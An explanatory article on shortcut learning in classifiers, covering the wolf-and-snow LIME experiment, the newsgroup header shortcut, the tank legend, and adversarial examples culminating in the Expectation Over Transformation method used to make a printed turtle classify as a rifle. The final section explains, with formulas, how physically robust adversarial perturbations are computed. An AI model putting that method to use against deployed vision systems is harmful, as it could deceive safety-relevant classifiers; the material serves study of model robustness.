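# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in deep networks: the wolf-and-snow and turtle-and-rifle cases

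## How a classifier is trained and tested, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model scores well on its test by following a rule that its makers did not intend, then does badly when conditions change. Much of the research concerns image classifiers built from deep neural networks. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photo, to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples.

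Two cases made the problem widely known. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow behind the animals. Another mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle because researchers had altered the turtle's surface to cause that error. Researchers disagree about whether the two failures have the same cause, and much of the disagreement is about how a classifier learns.

### Training and testing

A computer stores a photo as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn this list into a probability for each class, such as 0.8 for wolf and 0.2 for husky. The weights start at random values, so the first probabilities are worthless.

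Training needs a collection of photos, each with the right answer (the label) attached, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Most classifiers use cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the photo shows a wolf, a probability of 0.8 for wolf costs 0.22, an even 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.05 costs 3.00, so confident mistakes are expensive. The computer takes a small batch of photos, calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and takes the next batch. It does this many thousands of times. The goal, as *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, also sets it out, is the lowest average loss over the training examples. With cross-entropy that average is

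$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_w(y_k \mid x_k)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $N$ for the number of training photos, and $p_w(y_k \mid x_k)$ for the probability that the network with those weights gives to the correct label $y_k$ of photo $x_k$. Training looks for the weights that make $L(w)$ as small as possible. The formula has no term for the animal, and the labels don't specify which part of the photo they refer to. If responding to white ground lowers $L(w)$, training strengthens that response, just as it would strengthen a response to the shape of a muzzle.

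A large network can also lower its training loss by memorising individual photos. To check for this, developers split the collection at random, train on one part, and measure accuracy (the share of correct answers) on the other, called the test set. A network that has only memorised its training photos will do poorly on the test set. But a random split gives both parts similar mixes of places, cameras and photographers' habits, so a regularity that helps in training helps about as much in the test.

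Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues isolated shortcut learning in a toy problem, described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in positions that broke the pattern, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could sort them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the same answers on pictures from that source, so testing on more of them cannot show which rule the network learned. The rule it learns depends on other things, including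 its design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned the position rule here.

The same problem affects the choice between finished models, which developers usually compare on another held-out part of the data, the validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this set often contains the same misleading regularities as the training set, so accuracy stays high throughout the process and can drop sharply only after release.

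### A worked example

Suppose a collection holds 500 photos of wolves and 500 of huskies, and 475 of the wolves and 25 of the huskies stand on snow. A feature is any property of the input that a model computes and can use for its prediction, such as snow or the animal's shape. The animal's shape is the intended feature, the one the makers want the model to use. The correlation between snow and the label "wolf" is spurious because it holds in this collection, where 95% of the snowy photos show wolves, but may not hold where people use the model.

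A snow rule labels a picture "wolf" if it shows snow and "husky" if it doesn't. It gets 475 wolves and 475 huskies right, or 950 of 1,000 (95%). An animal rule uses only the animal's appearance. Huskies look a good deal like wolves, so we assume this rule is right 90% of the time, whatever the ground. On a random test set from this collection, the snow rule scores about five points higher.

Then someone uses both rules in a region where half the wolves and half the huskies stand on snow. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The snow rule now classifies 250 wolves and 250 huskies correctly, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss, while the animal rule's accuracy stays at 90%.

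| Group | Photos in the collection | Photos after the shift | Snow rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 475 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| Wolf without snow | 25 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Husky on snow | 25 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Husky without snow | 475 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| All photos, in the collection | 1,000 | | 95% | 90% |
| All photos, after the shift | | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

The snow rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on test data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The shift changes how many photos fall into each of the four groups, but not the accuracy within any group. The snow rule already scored 0% on two groups before the shift, but this had little effect on its average accuracy because those groups made up 5% of the collection. This is why researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.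 It is 0% for the snow rule and 90% for the animal rule, both before and after the shift.

The loss favours the snow rule too. If each rule attaches to its answers a probability equal to its accuracy in the collection, the average cross-entropy is 0.20 for the snow rule and 0.33 for the animal rule, and training moves towards the lower figure. (After the shift the snow rule's loss would be 1.52.)

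A network can use both features, but in this example that does not help the rare groups. Suppose the animal rule's errors are independent of the ground, and a photo shows a husky-like animal on snow. The snow gives odds of 19 to 1 for wolf and the animal gives odds of 9 to 1 for husky, so together they still favour wolf by about 2 to 1. The best combined classifier therefore uses the animal only to adjust its confidence, and its answer depends only on the ground. It mislabels every husky on snow even though it has learned the intended feature.

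### When the shortcut wins and when the rules tie

In the wolf example the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, while in the stars-and-moons problem the two rules score the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that these are different failures. In its example of the first kind, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photo does not show, so a network needs the ink to reach the best possible test score. But the ink would be missing if the network itself were making the diagnosis.

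To study cases where different rules score equally well on a test, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices during training. On ordinary test photos, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. When the intended rule and a shortcut score equally well on the ordinary test, a developer can get the intended rule without losing test accuracy, provided there is some way to steer training towards it. When the shortcut scores higher, the developer has to accept a lower score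 on that test to get the intended rule.

Real networks rarely rely on the background alone, as the snow rule does. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training photos, only 56 show waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test photos, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. That is poor for a choice between two classes, though far above the zero expected if the network used only the background. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the network classified essentially every training photo correctly, including the rare ones. To measure accuracy by group, someone must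 first suspect the background and sort the photos by it, and Delzer and Bender note that such sorting by hand is often infeasible.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers seldom mean this. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 4% appealed to causality. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (44% of papers) or is irrelevant to the task (36%). Other reasons were that it is harmful (28%) or unlike what a person would use (18%), and some papers gave more than one reason. The statistical definition would not serve developers very well, because a correlation can meet it and still be useful for prediction.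 Bright nights coincide with large tides because the moon causes both, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it still helps predict the tide. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness more often reflects what the developer or user expects, and is rarely a property of the data.

Papers define spurious correlation in different ways. *UNMASK* counts a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ as spuriously correlated if $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$ in the training data. In the wolf-and-snow example, the probability of the label "wolf" is 0.95 given snow and 0.5 overall. But a wolf-shaped muzzle satisfies the same inequality, so someone still has to decide which informative attributes are spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious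 Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines spuriousness relative to the task. The background is spurious if the task is to sort birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat, in which case the bird is spurious.

The survey also distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the photos, for instance if one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbirds. More careful collection can remove the signature, but even in a perfectly representative sample, waterbirds would still appear near water more often than other birds.

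*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed definition of a shortcut feature. Some authors define shortcut features by their success on test data that resembles the training data. Others call any feature a shortcut if a small, deliberate change to the input can disrupt it, which makes the turtle a shortcut case almost by definition.

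### Clever Hans and the tanks

Researchers often illustrate shortcuts with two older stories, only one of which is well supported by evidence. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught it arithmetic; it answered by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested it early in the twentieth century. In *Clever Hans*, he reports that when the horse had to tap the number on a card, it was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, it was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The cue was a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head at the right tap. In the other story, an army trains a network to find tanks in photos. The network passes its test but fails on new pictures, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures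 in one kind of weather and the empty landscapes in another. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, still teaches this story, with the words "Legend has it". That caution is justified, because *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the many versions, found that they contradict one another on the decade, the army, the kind of photo and the cue, and that none leads back to a first-hand report. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photos in 1964, but they mention no such failure. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in Los Angeles at about that time that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have checked, and retelling probably turned his suggestion into a result.

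## The wolf and snow case

Unlike the tank network, the wolf classifier did exist, and its builders described it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The paper introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains a single prediction by marking the parts of the input that led to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built the wolf classifier with a known fault to test whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier.

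### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME feeds a classifier altered copies of an input and uses the resulting probabilities to work out which parts of the input mattered. Because it does not use the classifier's internal workings, it can explain any classifier, not only deep networks.

Given a photo, LIME first cuts it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Any standard algorithm for this works, and a common choice is quickshift, which groups pixels close in both position and colour. Grimes, Church and colleagues (2020) report in *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* that quickshift splits a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into roughly 200 patches. A person can see that a patch is snow or an ear, which is seldom possible with a single pixel or the numbers inside a network.

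LIME then makes copies of the photo, in each of which it keeps a random number of randomly chosen superpixels and paints the rest grey. (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes a variant that fills each missing superpixel with its own mean colour.) The classifier gives a probability for every copy. LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original photo, so a copy with two grey superpixels counts for more than one with a hundred. It then fits a linear model to the probabilities, with one coefficient per superpixel and most coefficients forced to zero. The superpixels with the largest positive coefficients are the explanation.

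Ribeiro and colleagues write the general objective as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $f$ is the classifier, and $f(x)$ is the probability it gives to the class being explained, such as "wolf". $G$ is the family of simple models LIME may use, and $g$ is one of them. The term $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, where $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" selects the model with the smallest sum of these two terms, and that model is the explanation, $\xi(x)$.

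For photos, the simple models are linear, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, and the measure of bad imitation is a weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(g(z'_i) - f(z_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of altered copies. Copy $i$ appears in the sum both as the picture $z_i$ that the classifier receives and as the mask $z'_i$, a list with a 1 for every superpixel still showing and a 0 for every grey one. $w_g$ is a list of weights, one per superpixel, so $g(z'_i)$ is the sum of the weights of the superpixels still showing. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original $x$ and a copy $z$, which for images is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as that distance grows.

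The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if at most $K$ of the weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to $K$ patches. Trying every set of $K$ patches would take far too long, so LIME picks them with the Lasso, a regression method that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and then refits the remaining weights by least squares.

### A photo with three superpixels

Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a husky on snow a probability of 0.86 for "wolf", and the photo has only three superpixels: snow, head and body. These allow $2^3 = 8$ masks, few enough to use them all. To simplify the arithmetic, let $D^2$ be the number of grey superpixels and $\sigma^2 = 1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$, so that each grey superpixel halves a copy's weight. The linear model also gets a constant, $w_0$, which the formula above lacks, so that it can give the all-grey picture a nonzero probability.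 The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Snow | Head | Body | Probability of "wolf", $f(z)$ | Weight, $\pi_x(z)$ | Fitted value, $g(z')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
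| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

The loss is smallest with a constant of 0.20 and weights of +0.70 for the snow, −0.10 for the head and +0.05 for the body. With all eight masks and this choice of $\pi_x$, each weight is the average probability with the patch showing minus the average with the patch grey, both weighted by $\pi_x$. For the snow, the first average is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.93 + 0.25 \times 0.88}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25} = 0.867$$

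and the second, from the bottom four rows, is 0.167. The difference is 0.70.

The fit is close but not exact, with a remaining loss of 0.00135. Greying out the head raises the probability of "wolf" by 0.07 when the snow is showing and by 0.16 when it is not. A linear model can use only one figure for this effect. The fitted figure is 0.10, which is nearer to 0.07 because the copies with snow resemble the original more. If $K$ is 1, the explanation keeps only the snow, and the user sees the rest of the photo greyed out.

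A real photo with 200 patches has about $10^{60}$ masks, so LIME samples only some of them, typically a few thousand. Two runs on the same photo can give somewhat different explanations, although Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that the explanations approach a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception, a deep image network.

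### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their wolf classifier on 20 photos, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A classifier could therefore label all 20 correctly by detecting only snow.

The classifier had two parts. The first was Inception, a network Google had already trained on other photos, which Ribeiro and colleagues used only to turn each picture into a list of features. They took the features from its first max-pooling layer, an early stage that responds to things like colours and edges in small areas rather than to whole animals. The second part, and the only one trained on the wolf and husky photos, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

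On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Ribeiro and colleagues "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to see whether people would detect the fault.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw a balanced set of ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged from the answers whether each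 student had named the snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and the majority judgment counted.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named the snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The 12 students who named the snow at the start all had other guesses as well. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the students were much more certain afterwards that the snow was the deciding factor.

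The study had no comparison group that looked at the ten photos a second time without explanations, and answering the same questions again might make anyone more suspicious. The sample is also small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They report only totals, not how many students changed their minds in each direction, which affects how strong the result on trust is. If seven students lost trust and none gained it, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time (by a two-sided sign test, which assumes that changes in either direction are equally likely). If ten lost trust and three gained it, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be 9%. The result on the snow is stronger, since the probability is below 0.3% for any combination of changes that fits the totals.

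The experiment is fairly good evidence that people with some training can spot a planted shortcut when an explanation highlights it. But the conditions were favourable, because the snow filled whole patches of the picture, anyone could name it, and the ten photos included the two mistakes that revealed the rule. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow before they saw LIME's explanations.

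The experimenters chose the photos so that snow would separate the classes perfectly, so the wolf classifier is not evidence that deep networks find such shortcuts unprompted. Twenty photos of two similar animals also give a classifier very little chance of learning the difference between them. The part of the classifier that learned the rule was a logistic regression on simple features. The paper also applies LIME to a complete deep network, Inception, on a photo of an acoustic guitar, and finds no shortcut. Inception's top prediction was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for the right answer, and LIME marked the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this a reasonable mistake and a reason to trust the network more. Other researchers later found shortcuts that deep networks had learned without such a setup.

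Van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, rebuilt the experiment without the original photos. The new classifier was a logistic regression trained on the pixel colours of ten photos of wolves on snow and ten of huskies without snow. It got seven of ten test photos right, and when it mislabelled a husky on snow as a wolf, LIME mostly marked snowy patches. For a husky on bare ground, LIME marked nothing. The classifier had labelled that photo "husky" because it lacked snow, and greying out patches never adds snow. All 5,000 altered copies therefore kept the label "husky", and every patch got a weight of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues had noted a related limit, that no single patch can explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photo "retro". LIME's explanations also depend on the fill colour, a weakness that later tests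 of its reliability examined. Van Busschbach's explanations changed when the fill was black instead of grey, and *LIMEtree* (2020) reports the same for a photo of a husky on snow.

### The newsgroup posts

*Why Should I Trust You?* also describes a shortcut that nobody planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier than a deep network, to tell posts on atheism from posts on Christianity by the words they contained. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion group posts that is a standard benchmark for text classifiers. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts.

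When LIME explained one of the classifier's predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A University of Washington blog post by the first author, *LIME* (2016), also gives figures for the held-out posts, using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). The word appeared in almost 20% of them, and only two of those were about Christianity, so relying on it also improved accuracy on the test. The blog post then checks LIME's explanation of a message to which the forest gave a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and deleting both lowered the probability to about 0.31, as the weights predict.

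Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. To estimate how it would perform on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. They compared the original classifier with a cleaned version, trained after someone had manually removed many of the words that would not generalize.

| Accuracy on | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
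|---|---|---|
| Held-out newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A developer who chose by accuracy on the held-out posts would pick the classifier that does worse on the web pages, where it is only slightly better than chance. The shortcuts do not account for the original classifier's whole drop in accuracy. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways, and the cleaned classifier's accuracy also fell, by 19.6 points compared with the original's 36.7.

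Ribeiro and colleagues then showed explanations from both classifiers side by side to workers recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with up to six words marked per classifier, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and accuracy rose when an algorithm picked the posts to cover as many of the influential words as possible without repetition.

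In a further test, workers crossed out words that they thought the original classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. The classifier's accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers had never seen those pages. Each finished classifier took about 11 minutes of work, and workers had removed about 200 words from it on average.

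The newsgroups case is better evidence than the wolf and snow case on whether shortcuts arise by accident. The quirk was in a benchmark that researchers had used for years, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that many of them had unwittingly published classifiers that would not generalise. But the classifiers in this case were a support vector machine and a random forest, so it doesn't bear directly on deep networks either.

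### How the story changed in the retelling

The husky example became famous, but most people who retell it leave out that the fault was deliberate. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a June 2017 article in which Evgeniy Nikolaychuk describes a network that was supposed to learn to distinguish dogs from wolves but "learned incorrectly" to look at snow and grass. The essay compares this account with the original statement that the flawed training was intentional, and notes that the husky story resembles the tank story.

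The omission also occurs in UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), which reports on a talk that Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, gave that July. According to the article, a student of Singh's built a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours "that seemed to work—at first". The longer version from UCI Applied Innovation adds that this "seemingly accurate" classifier was only recognising snow, but doesn't mention that this was intentional. It is unclear from the write-up whether Singh or the reporter left that out.

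The robotics researcher Peter Haas went further in his TEDx talk, *The real reason to be afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the researchers "had no idea this was happening" until they rewrote the algorithm to explain itself. In fact, they had arranged for it to happen, and LIME explains a classifier from outside without rewriting anything. Haas uses the story to argue that even developers do not know what their systems are doing, but this experiment cannot support that conclusion because its developers knew exactly what theirs was doing. Shelley (2018) repeated the example in *AI*, a University of Waterloo blog post, as a case of a black-box system found on inspection to work in the wrong way.

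Research papers have made similar changes. Grimes and colleagues write that the classifier did extremely well on its training data but "performed poorly when used in practice", and that LIME then showed why. Nobody ever put the classifier to practical use. In *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases*, Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022) call the case a typical example of undesired bias in a neural network with "reasonable accuracy", and list it among cases where outside conditions inadvertently encourage a model to learn a biased rule. In *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023) introduce the case right after mentioning correlations that go undetected during development, and explain that the wolves "had been systematically photographed against a snowy background". The experimenters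 had selected the photos, but this wording reads as if wildlife photographers had a habit of photographing wolves in snow.

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares the classifier to Clever Hans. The comparison fairly describes the rule the classifier learned, but von Osten did not know he was giving his horse a cue, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues chose theirs deliberately. Their paper may have encouraged one of the errors, because its discussion of the results refers to the snow as something "the neural network was using", although it was the logistic regression that had learned about snow.

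*Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a blog post by the software company Aveni, retells the story with several details changed. It dates the paper to 2017, reports that the researchers "found something odd" in a model that did well at first, and puts the snow behind the huskies.

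## The turtle classified as a rifle and the sticker classified as a toaster

The wolf classifier misclassified ordinary photos of animals because of the ground they happened to stand on. The turtle, by contrast, is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original class.

### From altered pixels to printed signs

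The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a good image network to tolerate tiny changes to a picture, since such changes don't alter what the picture shows. To check, they took a photo $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ (the change made to the input) that would produce that label:

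$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ gives the network's answer, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. For every network and picture they tried, the search found a perturbation that was hard to see. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an early deep image network, classified photos of different things as ostriches after changes that averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range.

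Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations less than a tenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made for one model also sometimes fooled another, which is called transfer. Between two small networks with layers of different sizes, examples made for one fooled the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other, whereas somewhat stronger random noise fooled neither. Some examples fooled networks trained on entirely different photos, so they could not just be accidents of a single training run.

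*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the effect. That is fair for deep networks, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the whole field from that observation. As early as 2004, other researchers had tricked linear spam filters with a few well-chosen changes that left the emails readable.

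In these early experiments on images, researchers fed the altered picture into the network as a file. Photographing a picture adds noise and blur and changes the angle and light, any of which might wipe out a delicate pattern of pixels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3, a later version of the Google network that supplied the wolf classifier's features. Inception v3 still misclassified many of the images, although nobody had designed them to survive printing. But the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and software straightened each photo before the network received it.

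Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that adversarial examples would matter to a moving car. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one kind of attack, an object detector found 29% of the altered signs at the shorter distance, against 65% of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance it found 27% and 28%, so the perturbation made almost no difference, but the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. Another attack, on a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away. The experiment showed that a perturbation tends to work at a particular distance. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make examples that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might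 prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

Athalye (2017) replied the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. For example, enlarging one altered picture of a cat by only 0.2% made the network rank the right label above the wrong one, "desktop computer". But when the search for the perturbation accounted for random changes of scale, rotation and position, the resulting picture fooled the network under all of them.

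### Expectation Over Transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into a general method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), and extended it to solid objects. Their starting point was the usual objective for a single image:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ln P(y^* \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

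The original picture is $x$, the altered one is $x'$, and $d$ is the number of values that describe a picture. $P(y^* \mid x')$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class $y^*$, such as "rifle". The first condition limits the size of the perturbation to $\epsilon$, using the measure of distance specified by the subscript $p$. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the right label more probable for a fixed set of photos, but here the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to make a wrong label more probable. It needs access to the weights to calculate which adjustments help.

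Nothing in this objective concerns how the picture will look from another angle, so the solution can depend on the exact position of every pixel. EOT replaces the single picture with an average over many versions of it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \bigl[\, \ln P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2 \,\bigr]$$

$T$ is a collection of transformations that the attacker expects, $t$ is one drawn from it at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. For a flat image, $t$ might rotate, shift, enlarge or darken the picture and add noise. There are too many possible transformations to try them all, so each step of the search draws a fresh sample and improves the average over that sample.

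Because of the logarithm, a very low probability in even one view lowers the objective sharply. Suppose one altered picture gets a probability of 0.99 for "rifle" in nine views out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth, while another gets 0.6 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, 0.89 against 0.60, but the lower average logarithm, −0.93 against −0.51. The second picture, which works in every view, therefore scores higher on the objective before the penalty is applied.

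The term after the minus sign penalises visible differences between the altered and original versions. It measures them in LAB, a way of coding colours in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The penalty compares the two versions after the transformation because the aim is to limit how different the object looks in the photo. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between fooling the network and keeping the alteration hard to notice.

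For the turtle, $x$ is a texture, the flat colour pattern that covers the model's surface, and $t(x)$ is a computer-generated picture of a turtle with that texture in some pose, at some distance and in some light. The search has to know how a change to the texture would affect the network's answer. This is possible because simple rendering is linear in the texture. Once the pose and lighting are set, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the texture plus a constant, so the whole picture is

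$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where the matrix $M$ records which texture points show up in which pixels, and $b$ supplies the background. Say that one pixel on the shell takes 70% of its brightness from one texture point and 30% from another, and that brightening the pixel would raise the logarithm of the rifle probability at a rate of 2. Brightening the first point then raises it at a rate of 1.4 through this pixel, and brightening the second at a rate of 0.6. Adding up such contributions over all the pixels, and averaging them over the sampled poses, gives the direction in which to change each point. The computer works out a new $M$ and $b$ for every pose. The turtle's shape stays the same throughout.

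A simulation leaves out much of what happens between a file and a photo of a printed object, so Athalye and colleagues added camera noise, lighting changes and printer colour errors to the transformations. Their printer reproduced colours quite inaccurately, and they expected that a better one would have allowed a less visible perturbation.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues attacked a standard pretrained Inception v3, which classifies 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly. They tested EOT on 1,000 flat images, then on 200 simulated objects, and finally on two printed ones. The simulated objects came from ten 3D models, including a dog, an orange, a sofa and a taxi, each with textures for 20 different target classes. They chose all the target classes at random, including "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

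| What the network received | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class | Correct without the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 simulated objects, each in 100 random poses | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photos | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photos | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

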